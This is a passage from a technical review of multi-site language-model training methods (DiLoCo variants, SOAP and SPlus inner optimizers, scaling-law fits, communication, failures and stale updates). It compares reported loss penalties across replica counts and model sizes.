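| 64 | 3.062 | +10.9% | +6.3% | 2.716 | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | 3.160 | +16.5% | +9.7% | | | |

With 64 replicas, IsoLoCo reduced the larger model's loss from 2.863 to 2.716. This comparison somewhat overstates how much IsoLoCo reduces the penalty, because a single IsoLoCo replica already beats synchronous AdamW. Relative to a single IsoLoCo replica, the smaller model's loss rises by 11.2% at 128 replicas, still less than the 16.9% for standard DiLoCo measured the same way.

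IsoLoCo's improvement over DiLoCo shrinks when the replicas average less often. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 0.061 lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 but only 0.017 lower at H = 240. Sites with slow connections need long intervals, so they would gain less from IsoLoCo. MuLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo stayed roughly constant over a similar range of intervals.

IsoLoCo's best learning rates also change as replicas are added. From 1 replica to 128, the best inner rate fell by a factor of 16 and the best outer rate rose by a factor of 6. Agarwala's rule for plain SGD would change each by a factor of about 11, in the same directions. However, when Belilovsky and colleagues kept the eight-replica settings for 64 replicas of the larger model, they reached 2.734, only 0.7% above the retuned result.

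### Rotating before normalizing

SOAP and SPlus address the correlations that AdamW leaves in place. Both build on Shampoo, an older optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight matrix. With G as the gradient, one is an average of GGᵀ, which records how the gradient's rows vary together, and the other is an average of GᵀG, which does the same for its columns. The eigenvectors of these averages, collected in the matrices Q_L and Q_R, define axes along which the gradient's components are less correlated.

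Each step has three parts. The optimizer first rotates the momentum M, the running average of gradients, onto the new axes by computing Q_LᵀMQ_R. It then normalizes each entry and rotates the result back. The two differ only in the middle part:

- **SOAP** divides each rotated entry by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, as AdamW does on the original axes.
- **SPlus** keeps only the sign of each rotated entry, so every entry becomes 1 or −1.

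In the earlier example, the noise in two weights has a correlation of 0.9, so almost all of it lies along the diagonal on which the weights move together. If the current momentum is 0.8 for one weight and 0.6 for the other, its components are 0.99 along that diagonal and 0.14 along the other diagonal.

| | Update along first diagonal | Update along second diagonal | Noise variance, first | Noise variance, second |
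|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| SOAP | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| SPlus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SOAP and SPlus spread the noise evenly. Shampoo would do so only partially, cutting the ratio between the two variances from 19 to about 4.4.

In practice, the rotations are imperfect and leave some correlation. Belilovsky and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise, SPlus reduces this remaining correlation while SOAP preserves it. Keeping only the signs, as SPlus does, lowers a correlation of 0.3 to 0.19, for example. SPlus also doesn't need to estimate a running average of squared gradients, which helps when a replica sees only a few sequences per step.

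Averaging over replicas restores some of the size information lost by keeping only each entry's sign. Suppose that in synchronous training the signal in one rotated entry is positive and half as large as the noise. The entry's sign then averages 0.383 over many draws. With 64 replicas, each replica's noise is eight times as large, and the average sign drops to 0.050. Making the learning rate eight times as large scales this average to 0.399, within about 4% of the synchronous value. The proof behind this calculation covers only one step from a shared starting state.

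### Results up to 96 replicas

Belilovsky and colleagues trained the 512-million-parameter model with each inner optimizer at H = 30. Each run's penalty, in brackets, is measured against synchronous training with the same optimizer.

| Replicas | SPlus | SOAP | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 2.610 | 2.563 | 2.586 | 2.646 |
| 8 | 2.610 (0.0%) | 2.579 (+0.6%) | 2.615 (+1.1%) | 2.691 (+1.7%) |
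| 16 | 2.618 (+0.3%) | 2.598 (+1.4%) | 2.637 (+2.0%) | 2.726 (+3.0%) |
| 32 | 2.625 (+0.6%) | 2.618 (+2.1%) | 2.677 (+3.5%) | 2.785 (+5.3%) |
| 64 | 2.646 (+1.4%) | 2.649 (+3.4%) | 2.738 (+5.9%) | 2.881 (+8.9%) |
| 96 | 2.663 (+2.0%) | 2.676 (+4.4%) | 2.787 (+7.7%) | 2.958 (+12%) |

SOAP has the lowest loss up to 32 replicas, and SPlus is slightly ahead at 64 and 96. In the smaller model, the penalties at 64 replicas were 3.1% for SPlus, 4.8% for SOAP, 8.0% for Shampoo, 8.5% for Muon and 11% for AdamW.

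The ranking matches how much noise each optimizer leaves in directions of high curvature. With 64 replicas, the curvature along the noisiest direction was at least 460 times the average for a random direction with AdamW, 47 to 100 times with Muon, about 5 times with SOAP and 1.5 times with SPlus.

These optimizers greatly reduce the penalty for going from a few replicas to many. With AdamW, the loss is 9.9% higher at 96 replicas than at 8. With the best optimizer at each count, SOAP at 8 and SPlus at 96, it is 3.3% higher.

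The separate β₂ test suggests that the AdamW column somewhat understates AdamW's performance. But AdamW's result in that test, 2.849 on 64 replicas, is still 0.2 worse than SOAP or SPlus.

### Which synchronous run to compare with

The 64-replica SPlus run ended at a loss of 2.646. This is 1.4% worse than synchronous SPlus, 3.2% worse than synchronous SOAP and the same as synchronous AdamW. The comparisons with SOAP and AdamW also reflect the change of optimizer.

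Comparing a run with its own optimizer's synchronous result isolates the harm done by splitting, which is useful for studying causes, but it makes an optimizer with a weak baseline look better. SPlus probably benefits from this. In a synchronous run, each rotated entry of the update can only be 1 or −1. When eight replicas average their signs, an entry on which they all agree stays at full size, while a five-to-three split shrinks to a quarter. The average therefore contains information about confidence that is missing from the synchronous update. Belilovsky and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on majority voting, for why eight SPlus replicas slightly outperformed synchronous SPlus in the smaller model. Their version of SPlus also omits a weight-averaging step from the original method.

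A developer choosing between one large site and many small ones could pick a different optimizer for each, so the relevant baseline is the best available synchronous run, which here is SOAP at 2.563.

| 96 replicas, 512M | Penalty against own baseline | Penalty against synchronous SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| SOAP | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Muon | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| AdamW | 12% | 15.4% |

By this measure, SPlus's lead over SOAP at 96 replicas shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. Belilovsky and colleagues say degradation beyond 50 replicas is below 3% with SOAP or SPlus, but their table supports this only for SPlus in the larger model, measured against SPlus's own baseline.

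Even 3.9% may understate the penalty, since a single site could also use an outer optimizer. IsoLoCo with one replica improved on synchronous AdamW by 1.7% at this model size. If an outer optimizer also improved single-site SOAP, the gap between one site and 96 would be wider.

The best synchronous loss was 2.816 for the smaller run and 2.563 for the larger one. With 96 replicas, SPlus reached 2.663, preserving about 60% of that improvement, while AdamW lost all of it.

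### Muon's poor result with one inner step

The H = 1 experiment by Belilovsky and colleagues covered the other inner optimizers too. The table shows the smaller model on 64 replicas.

| | H = 1, plain averaging | H = 30, Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.912 | 2.942 |
| SOAP | 2.958 | 2.951 |
| Shampoo | 3.097 | 3.069 |
| AdamW | 3.157 | 3.208 |
| Muon | 3.417 | 3.099 |

Muon drops from fourth place to last, with a loss 20% above its synchronous result. Belilovsky and colleagues suspect that the lack of outer momentum is the cause, which is plausible given how Muon works. SOAP and SPlus take their axes from statistics gathered over many steps, but Muon takes its directions from the current momentum alone. With only four sequences per step, many of the weak patterns in a replica's momentum are probably noise, and Muon amplifies them to the same strength as the real patterns. Outer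 momentum combines updates from many rounds, so it could cancel much of that noise.

An experiment with H = 1 and the usual outer momentum would test this explanation. The existing result suggests that evening out each replica's steps is not enough to make them average well, but it isn't evidence against MuLoCo in normal use, where synchronization intervals are longer.

### Why IsoLoCo can overtake MuLoCo

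Muon leaves the outer step to correct differences in singular values that arise when the replicas' updates are averaged. Suppose three of four replicas produce an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the fourth produces one with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Each update has two singular values of 1, but their average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), with singular values of 1 and 0.5. IsoLoCo acts after averaging and would set both values to 0.75.

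This also strengthens the pattern on which the replicas disagreed, so the benefit is not obvious in advance. In tests with eight replicas, nearly all of IsoLoCo's gain came from weakening the strong patterns.

Horoi and colleagues found that, with β₂ fixed at 0.95, MuLoCo was about 0.5% better than IsoLoCo at 32 replicas and about 0.7% worse at 128. IsoLoCo benefits more from adjusting β₂ to the local batch because it relies more on AdamW. With that adjustment, IsoLoCo reached 2.702 in the larger model on 64 replicas, compared with 2.738 for MuLoCo.

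The two methods can also be combined. With 32 or more replicas, using Muon inside the replicas and IsoLoCo for the outer step gave the smaller model the lowest loss of the methods Horoi and colleagues compared. At 128 replicas, the loss was about 3.13, which is 0.9% lower than with IsoLoCo alone. The gains overlap because both methods reduce the same kind of imbalance.

Neither MuLoCo nor IsoLoCo matches SOAP or SPlus at high replica counts. With 64 replicas of the larger model, IsoLoCo was about 2% worse than either, even with the adjusted β₂.

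### Memory and computation

Muon stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Thérien and colleagues report that MuLoCo needs total memory equal to three copies of the model's parameters, compared with four for DiLoCo. In a test with a 3.1-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, Muon's extra matrix multiplications made each step about 1% slower.

IsoLoCo equalizes singular values only once per round, so at H = 30 it does this one-thirtieth as often as MuLoCo. But the exact decomposition is slow on GPUs, so Horoi and colleagues built a version that uses Newton–Schulz iteration instead, which made training about 15% faster overall. Newton–Schulz doesn't compute the individual singular values, so this version replaces their mean with their root mean square, which in the 2-by-2 example is 6.4 instead of 5. With eight replicas, its loss was 2.902, compared with 2.889 for the exact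 version.

SOAP and SPlus need the most memory. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, they keep one m-by-m and one n-by-n record of how gradients vary together. The largest hidden matrices in the 512-million-parameter model measure 1,536 by 5,440. For a matrix of that size, the two records in the basic form of the method hold almost four times as many numbers as the weights, and their eigenvectors take up the same amount of memory again.

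A site with many chips can divide this state among them, so Belilovsky and colleagues consider training across datacenters a good fit. They also cite a 2026 study of ordinary training, using models with several billion parameters, in which a stabilized form of SOAP slightly outperformed Muon at very large batch sizes. That suggests SOAP is workable in large models, but the study did not split training among replicas. IsoLoCo is easier for a small site with little spare memory.

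### How far the evidence has been checked

Benjamin Thérien and Eugene Belilovsky co-wrote all three papers behind these results, and Stefan Horoi co-wrote two. The papers support one another to some extent. For example, MuLoCo outperformed DiLoCo in all three papers and on two text collections. But the researchers share methods and assumptions, so confirmation by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another result from the same one. The code for MuLoCo and IsoLoCo is public, which makes such checks easier.

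The split-training results for SOAP and SPlus most need confirmation, because they show the largest improvement and come from a single paper. That paper tested only two small models, with at most 30 steps between averagings. It doesn't show whether SPlus would keep its advantage over the hundreds of steps that poorly connected sites might need.

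## Whether the penalty shrinks as models grow

The largest model that any of these groups trained on more than 16 replicas had 512 million parameters. If the loss penalty shrinks as models grow, a much larger model trained across as many sites would have a smaller penalty than these experiments found.

Charles and colleagues' tuned runs give the clearest evidence that the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion.

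### Separate formulas and a joint one

Charles and colleagues fitted a power law, L = A × N^α, to the losses of each kind of run. A more negative α means loss falls faster as the model grows. The last column gives the model size at which each law meets the one for synchronous training.

| | A | α | Equals synchronous training at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 18.129 | −0.0953 | |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 18.363 | −0.0961 | 9 million |
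| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 18.768 | −0.0969 | 2.5 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 19.762 | −0.0992 | 4 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 21.051 | −0.1018 | 10 billion |

With more replicas, the loss starts higher but falls faster as models grow, so each law eventually drops below the synchronous one. For four replicas, A is 1.090 times the synchronous value and the exponents differ by 0.0039. The two laws meet where N^0.0039 = 1.090, at about 4 billion parameters, so on this reading the penalty disappears at a size developers passed long ago.

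They also fitted one joint law to all the DiLoCo runs:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

The joint law implies that the penalty does not shrink as models grow, because model size N and replica count M affect the loss independently. Doubling the number of replicas multiplies the loss by 2^0.0116, a rise of 0.8%, whether the model has 35 million parameters or a trillion.

The joint law predicts that the loss with eight replicas is 2.4% higher than with one at every model size, but in the tuned runs the difference fell from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion. The law uses the same model-size exponent for every number of replicas, so it gives an average penalty and misses the decline.

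The separate laws describe the trend but give implausible results when extrapolated far enough. At a trillion parameters, they predict a loss for eight replicas that is 3% below synchronous training and 2% below a single replica. An outer optimizer can explain why one replica beats synchronous training, but nothing in the method explains why dividing the work among eight replicas would improve the model further.

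The crossing points are also very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Rounding in the published values could change the difference between two exponents by up to 0.0001. For two replicas, that alone could move the crossing point from 2.5 billion parameters to anywhere between 0.7 and 11 billion.

### Training at 4 and 10 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues tested their predictions by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion. Searching for the best settings was impractical at these sizes, so they took learning rates and batch sizes from fitted laws. The table compares the measured penalties with those that the separate loss laws predict.

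| | 2.4B predicted | 2.4B measured | 4B predicted | 4B measured | 10B predicted | 10B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | −0.44% | −0.39% | −0.49% | −0.22% | −0.56% | −0.19% |
| M = 2 | 0.00% | −0.13% | −0.07% | −0.18% | −0.22% | −0.19% |
| M = 4 | +0.20% | +0.26% | 0.00% | +0.27% | −0.35% | +0.29% |
| M = 8 | +0.91% | +1.07% | +0.57% | no run | −0.02% | no run |

The prediction for two replicas held up well. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas reached a loss of 2.086, slightly better than the synchronous 2.090. Four replicas reached 2.096 and were still worse than synchronous training, although the laws predicted that they would be better. Their penalty stayed near 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters instead of continuing to fall. (Charles and colleagues print the penalty for four replicas at 4 billion parameters as 0.18%, but their losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27%.)

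They did not train any model above 2.4 billion parameters on eight replicas, so the predicted crossing at 10 billion remains untested.

### Why the four-replica penalty stopped falling

The penalty levelled off at the point where Charles and colleagues stopped tuning their settings and began predicting them, so poor settings may have hidden a further decline. For DiLoCo, they tried predictions from laws fitted separately for each replica count and from laws fitted jointly across counts. With a single replica of the 10-billion-parameter model, the separate laws led to a loss of 2.103 and the joint laws to 2.086. This 0.8% difference is almost three times the penalty with four replicas.

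Synchronous training had only one set of predicted settings. If these were as poor as the separate predictions for one replica, a well-tuned synchronous run would have reached a lower loss, and the true penalties would be higher than the table shows. The table could therefore overstate or understate the penalties.

Chance is another possible cause. Each result comes from one run, and the four-replica gap is only 0.006 at both 4 and 10 billion parameters. Two synchronous runs of the same 512-million-parameter model, from separate papers, differed by about twice as much.

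The laws are also plain power laws, which predict that loss keeps falling towards zero, whereas real losses approach a floor. For synchronous training at 10 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of 2.02, but the actual run reached 2.09. This 3.5% error is about 12 times the penalty in question. Even within the tuned range, laws fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters were off by an average of 1.2% when predicting losses at 2.4 billion.

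### How a floor changes the meaning of the penalty

If the loss has a floor, the percentage penalty can shrink as models grow even when splitting adds the same proportion to the part of the loss above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and splitting always adds 10% to that part. A small model with a synchronous loss of 2.7 ends at 2.8, a penalty of 3.7%. A large model with a synchronous loss of 1.9 ends at 1.92, a penalty of 1.1%.

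The compute multiplier avoids this problem. It is the factor by which a split run's compute must increase to match the other run's loss. Charles and colleagues fitted four formulas, three of them with a floor E, to the smaller models and measured each formula's error on the 2.4-billion-parameter runs. The last two columns compare several replicas with one and follow from the algebra.

| Formula for the loss | Average error at 2.4B | Percentage penalty as N grows | Compute multiplier as N grows |
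|---|---|---|---|
| A N^α M^β | 0.44% | constant | constant |
| A N^α M^β + E | 0.35% | shrinks towards zero | constant |
| A N^(α+βM) + E | 0.25% | eventually shrinks towards zero | grows |
| A N^α + B M^β + E | 0.43% | grows | grows |

The formula with the smallest error implies that as models grow, the percentage penalty shrinks but the extra compute needed to offset it increases. More replicas raise the loss, so β in that formula must be positive, and a positive β makes the loss above the floor fall more slowly with model size when M, the number of replicas, is higher.

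The test can't show which formula is right, because the errors are as large as the penalties for two or four replicas. The errors also look smaller than they would on new data, because Charles and colleagues used the 2.4-billion-parameter losses to choose among many fits of each formula. They say that finding the right formula is an open problem.

### A second set of models

Thérien and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 16 replicas and models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. They tuned the inner learning rate and batch size at every model size, but chose the outer settings at 416 million parameters and reused them for the other sizes. Charles and colleagues had found that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and hardly at all on model size, at least for models with 335 million parameters or more.

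| Penalty | 150M | 416M | 914M | 1.8B | 3.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | +0.4% | +0.5% |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | +1.1% | +0.6% | +0.3% | +0.7% | +1.0% |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | +2.8% | +1.9% | +1.6% | +1.5% | +1.7% |
| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | +5.3% | +4.7% | +3.4% | +3.6% | +3.3% |
| MuLoCo, 8 replicas | +1.7% | +0.7% | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| MuLoCo, 16 replicas | +3.1% | +2.8% | +1.9% | +2.0% | +1.7% |

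With 16 replicas, the penalty fell as models grew, by more than a third for DiLoCo and by nearly half for MuLoCo, the variant that uses Muon inside the replicas. With two to eight replicas, it didn't fall steadily. Thérien and colleagues are uncertain why their results differ from the earlier ones, but suggest that differences in tuning, data, learning-rate schedule and final-loss calculation may explain it.

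Uneven baselines probably explain part of the pattern. A single DiLoCo replica beat synchronous AdamW by 1.2% at 416 and 914 million parameters but by only 0.1% at 1.8 billion. The synchronous runs at the two smaller sizes may have been poorly tuned, which would make the penalties there look too small. The loss with eight replicas was 3.4% higher than with a single replica at 150 million parameters and 2.1% higher at 3.1 billion. With four replicas, the difference fell only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

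The two groups disagree more sharply about compute. The table's compute multiplier for AdamW is an estimate based on how fast the synchronous loss fell from one model size to the next.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 8 replicas | 1.6 (180M) | 1.3 (2.4B) |
| Thérien and colleagues, 8 replicas | 1.4 (150M) | 1.4 (3.1B) |
| Thérien and colleagues, 16 replicas | 1.9 (150M) | 1.9 (3.1B) |

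In the first group's runs, larger models did lose less from splitting. In the second group's runs, a split model needed about the same proportion of extra compute at the smallest and largest model sizes, and the percentage penalty fell because loss responds less to compute in larger models. These are rough estimates from single runs, but they show that the percentage penalty can fall even when the proportion of extra compute needed does not.

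### Training at 15 billion parameters

Thérien and colleagues did six training runs, including the 15-billion-parameter DiLoCo runs described earlier, all on 305 billion tokens and with settings predicted from smaller models. They published two different sets of final losses for these runs, one beside the benchmark scores and one in an appendix.

| 15-billion-parameter run | Global batch (tokens) | Loss, main table | Penalty | Loss, appendix | Penalty |
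|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous AdamW | 2 million | 1.887 | | 1.901 | |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 1 million | 1.891 | +0.2% | 1.877 | −1.3% |
| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 4 million | 1.906 | +1.0% | 1.910 | +0.4% |
| Synchronous Muon | 4 million | 1.864 | | 1.875 | |
| MuLoCo, 1 replica | 16 million | 1.884 | +1.1% | 1.878 | +0.2% |
| MuLoCo, 16 replicas | 8 million | 1.917 | +2.8% | 1.902 | +1.4% |

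The two sets differ even on which method did better with 16 replicas. Thérien and colleagues do not explain the difference, but one set may contain final validation losses and the other averages over roughly the last five or six rounds. They describe averaging this way because the last recorded value can be too high or too low by chance.

The batch sizes add further uncertainty. Thérien and colleagues chose the 16-million-token batch for single-replica MuLoCo from a trend that included a misleading result at 3.1 billion parameters. They later concluded that this batch was probably larger than ideal, so the run could have reached a somewhat lower loss with a smaller one.

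The range is narrower when the comparison is with a single replica. Depending on the table, the loss with 16 replicas was 0.8% or 1.8% higher than with one for DiLoCo, and 1.7% or 1.3% higher for MuLoCo. At 3.1 billion parameters, it was 3.7% higher for DiLoCo and 2.0% higher for MuLoCo. The gap in benchmark scores also shrank. On the average of seven tests, DiLoCo with 16 replicas scored 2.2 points below synchronous AdamW at 3.1 billion parameters and 0.5 points below it at 15 billion. MuLoCo's deficit against synchronous Muon fell from 2.9 points to 0.9.

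The percentage penalty with 16 replicas therefore probably kept shrinking between 3.1 and 15 billion parameters, to around 1 or 2%. Any forecast of whether it will reach zero depends on the assumed loss floor. Thérien and colleagues fitted L = aC^α + E, where C is total compute and E is the floor, and a floor of 1.711 fit best. With that floor, DiLoCo on 16 replicas improved slightly more slowly than synchronous AdamW (α = −0.191 versus −0.195), so its compute multiplier would grow with scale. MuLoCo on 16 replicas improved at the same rate as synchronous Muon.

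However, a floor of 1.711 is probably too high. The fitted law predicts a loss of 1.95 for synchronous AdamW at 15 billion parameters, but the actual loss was lower in both tables. When Thérien and colleagues assumed lower floors, their fits predicted that MuLoCo with many replicas would eventually overtake synchronous Muon. A plain power law with no floor, fitted to models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, missed the 15-billion-parameter losses by about 16% on average, compared with 5 to 6% for laws with a floor.

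### More than 16 replicas

For larger replica counts, these groups report only a comparison between models with 178 and 512 million parameters. Belilovsky and colleagues found smaller penalties in the larger model for nearly every combination of optimizer and replica count. With 64 replicas, roughly tripling the model size reduced the penalty by about 20% for AdamW, 30% for SOAP and more than half for SPlus. The exceptions were at eight replicas, where the penalty stayed near 1% for Muon and near zero for SPlus.

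In Charles and colleagues' AdamW runs, a similar increase in model size cut the penalty at eight replicas by about a quarter. AdamW's penalty therefore seems to follow a similar trend at 64 replicas and at eight over this range of model sizes, although the larger model's local batches were also four times as large.

Model size may also affect how long replicas can train between averagings. Charles and colleagues varied this interval from 1 to 300 steps and found that longer intervals raised the loss less in larger models. The Streaming DiLoCo runs by Douillard and colleagues do not clearly show this effect. With four replicas, lengthening the interval from 30 to 100 steps raised the loss by about 1% at both 35 million and 1 billion parameters, though rounding could hide a moderate difference between the two sizes. Neither group tested long intervals with dozens of replicas in a large model.

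### Extrapolating to frontier models

Thérien and colleagues expect the largest compute-optimal models of the near future to have 2 to 15 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 17,000 times the compute of their 15-billion-parameter run, and about 15 million times that of the 512-million-parameter runs with 64 or 96 replicas. The largest model Charles and colleagues tuned needs only about 4,700 times the compute of their smallest.

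Frontier models may also differ in design from those tested. Thérien and colleagues caution that they tested only dense models at 20 tokens per parameter, and that their trends may not hold for models several orders of magnitude larger. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch. Splitting the batch among replicas leaves each copy of an expert with even fewer, so these models might lose more performance from small local batches than dense ones.

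The safest result to extrapolate is that loss rises with the number of replicas. This held at every model size that either group tuned, from one replica up to the largest number tested. The apparent exceptions, such as two replicas matching one at 10 billion parameters, come from runs whose settings were predicted rather than tuned.

For two to four replicas, it is reasonable to expect a penalty below 1% for a well-tuned dense model at larger scales, since the penalty was at most 0.3% at 10 billion parameters and showed no sign of growing. For 16 replicas, 1 to 2% at 15 billion parameters is a plausible starting estimate, but the penalty may not disappear as models grow. Offsetting even a small penalty can also take substantial extra compute at this scale. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the synchronous loss fell so slowly that the 0.29% penalty with four replicas corresponds to about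 9% more compute, compared with about 6% for the 0.26% penalty at 2.4 billion.

The data do not support a numerical forecast for 64 or more replicas. If AdamW's penalty kept falling by a fifth with each tripling of model size, it would drop from 8.9% to about 4.5% at 15 billion parameters and to about 1.7% at 2 trillion. But these figures extrapolate from two data points across a nearly 4,000-fold increase in size, and the four-replica penalty stopped falling after a much smaller increase.

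## Waiting, failures and traffic as sites are added

The loss penalty is measured between runs that perform the same number of operations, so it doesn't include the time chips spend idle. In a split run, chips may wait for data to cross the network, for a slower site to finish or for a failed one to recover. If they compute only 84% of the time, the run takes 19% longer, but the finished model is no worse. Several methods shorten the wait by accepting a less accurate average, which raises the loss.

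### Traffic per site

Sites usually average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce, which gives every site the same average. In the common ring version, each of M sites cuts its pseudo-gradient into M equal pieces and sends data only to the next site in the ring.

1. In each of M − 1 steps, every site passes on one piece, and the next site adds its own version of that piece. Each site ends up with the complete sum of one piece.
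2. In another M − 1 steps, the completed sums travel round the ring until every site has all of them.

Each site therefore sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the model. The table applies this to a 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight and assumes that every step takes at least 50 milliseconds because of distance.

| Sites | Sent per site | Sent by all sites | Steps in sequence | Delay from distance |
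|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 GB | 40 GB | 2 | 0.1 s |
| 8 | 35 GB | 280 GB | 14 | 0.7 s |
| 16 | 37.5 GB | 600 GB | 30 | 1.5 s |
| 64 | 39.4 GB | 2,520 GB | 126 | 6.3 s |
| 128 | 39.7 GB | 5,080 GB | 254 | 12.7 s |

Going from 8 sites to 128 raises the traffic per site by 13%, but total traffic and the delay both rise about 18-fold. A delay of 12.7 seconds matters little if a round lasts several minutes, but at H = 30 and 0.8 seconds per training step, a round has only 24 seconds of computing. Tree-shaped exchanges need fewer communication steps in sequence.

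Even a site with few chips needs a fast link, because it still exchanges the whole model. Koneputugodage and colleagues simulated replicas that each run on one GPU with a 200-megabit link. Going from 8 replicas to 16 with the same local batch lowered DiLoCo's utilization, the share of time spent computing, only from 53% to 51%. When the local batch halved, each GPU finished its steps in half the time but had just as much to send, and utilization fell to 34%. Dividing a fixed pool of chips among more sites resembles the first case, because each site has fewer chips but also a smaller batch, so its steps take just as long.

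Compression reduces the traffic at any number of sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09%, and sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

### Waiting for the slowest site

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site waits until the last one has finished its inner steps. Suppose each site's time per round varies randomly around an average of 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. On average, the slower of two sites then finishes after about 103 seconds, the slowest of 16 after 109, and the slowest of 64 after 112.

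Random variation therefore adds little delay, even with many sites. A permanently slow site or link is worse, because it holds up every round, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tested eight replicas on two generations of chips. The slowest replicas ran 18% behind the fastest, and the test added another 10% of variation. When all eight waited for one another, goodput, the share of available chip time that goes into useful steps, was 84%.

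### When one failure stops the run

A missing site does more damage than a slow one if the others can't continue without it. If each site is available 99% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all M sites are up is 0.99^M.

| Sites | All sites up | Length of run compared with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.02 times |
| 8 | 92% | 1.08 times |
| 16 | 85% | 1.17 times |
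| 64 | 53% | 1.90 times |
| 128 | 28% | 3.62 times |

On average, 99% of the computing power is available, whatever the number of sites. Nearly all the lost time at 64 sites comes from healthy sites waiting for broken ones.

This calculation applies to power cuts and severed cables, which can affect a small site as easily as a large one. The number of chip failures depends instead on the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, whether the chips are at one site or a hundred. If the run can continue without the affected replica, dividing the chips among more replicas helps, because each failure stops a smaller share of them.

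### Averaging whichever replicas are ready

Decoupled DiLoCo lets the run continue in this way. Its replicas, called learners, never wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, with one part for each learner. It works as follows:

1. The weights form 24 fragments. The syncer averages one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps.
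2. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, usually just one. If the schedule has slack, it waits slightly longer so that more can take part.
3. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since the last update, and especially to those that used larger batches. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
4. The outer optimizer updates the fragment. The learners, which have meanwhile taken about two more steps, replace their own version with the new one.

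A learner that returns after a long absence copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy one.

The researchers modelled goodput assuming that each chip fails once a year. The one-learner case is synchronous training that can continue on fewer chips after pausing to reconfigure.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
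| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Under simulated failures, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as one learner with 150,000, because each of the eight also has 150,000 chips. The actual training runs used only thousands of chips.

The short extra wait in step 2 turns out to matter a great deal for quality. In the test with two generations of chips, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model in three ways:

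| Rule for averaging | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, plus a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Averaging too few learners at a time reduced waiting but made the model much worse. The short wait prevented nearly all of that loss in quality without lowering goodput.

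Adding learners raises goodput but can reduce quality. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, going from 8 learners to 16 raised goodput from 88% to 93%, while the text score fell from 55.4 to 53.9 and the image score from 36.6 to 35.1. Without failures, the text score barely changed, but the image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The drop in quality at 16 learners therefore seems to come mainly from the number of replicas, not from missing or late ones. The researchers expect the drop to be smaller with larger models and longer training.

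How the syncer combines updates also matters more at 16 learners than at 8. Averaging nearly perpendicular updates shortens the result, so Decoupled DiLoCo averages their lengths and directions separately for most of the weights. Compared with plain averaging, this raised the image score from 34.2 to 37.6 at 8 learners and from 28.2 to 33.6 at 16.

The paper gives benchmark scores for these runs but not their final losses. It does report relative losses for a test in which four learners were always available and up to 12 more joined for part of the run. With the same total compute, adding 12 learners shortened training by 38% and raised the reported loss by 0.23%.

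The researchers also trained mixture-of-experts models on eight learners. One with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9 on text and 55.1 on images, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 for synchronous training. This is some evidence that such models tolerate eight learners, but little evidence about how they would perform with more.

In a physical test, eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as eight learners in one datacenter. Synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 times slower, but the researchers had reserved no extra bandwidth for it and call the comparison somewhat contrived.

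### Stale updates

An update is stale if the shared weights have changed since the replicas computed it. Suppose a single weight starts at 10, its best value is 0, and each pseudo-gradient is half the current distance. Without delay, plain averaging takes the weight to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. If every pseudo-gradient arrives four rounds late, the first five are all based on the starting value of 10, so together they subtract 25 and take the weight to −15. Corrections for this overshoot also arrive late, so the weight reaches −17.5 before it swings back to almost 29. Smaller steps would prevent these growing swings. Outer momentum makes them more likely because it keeps applying old updates in later rounds.

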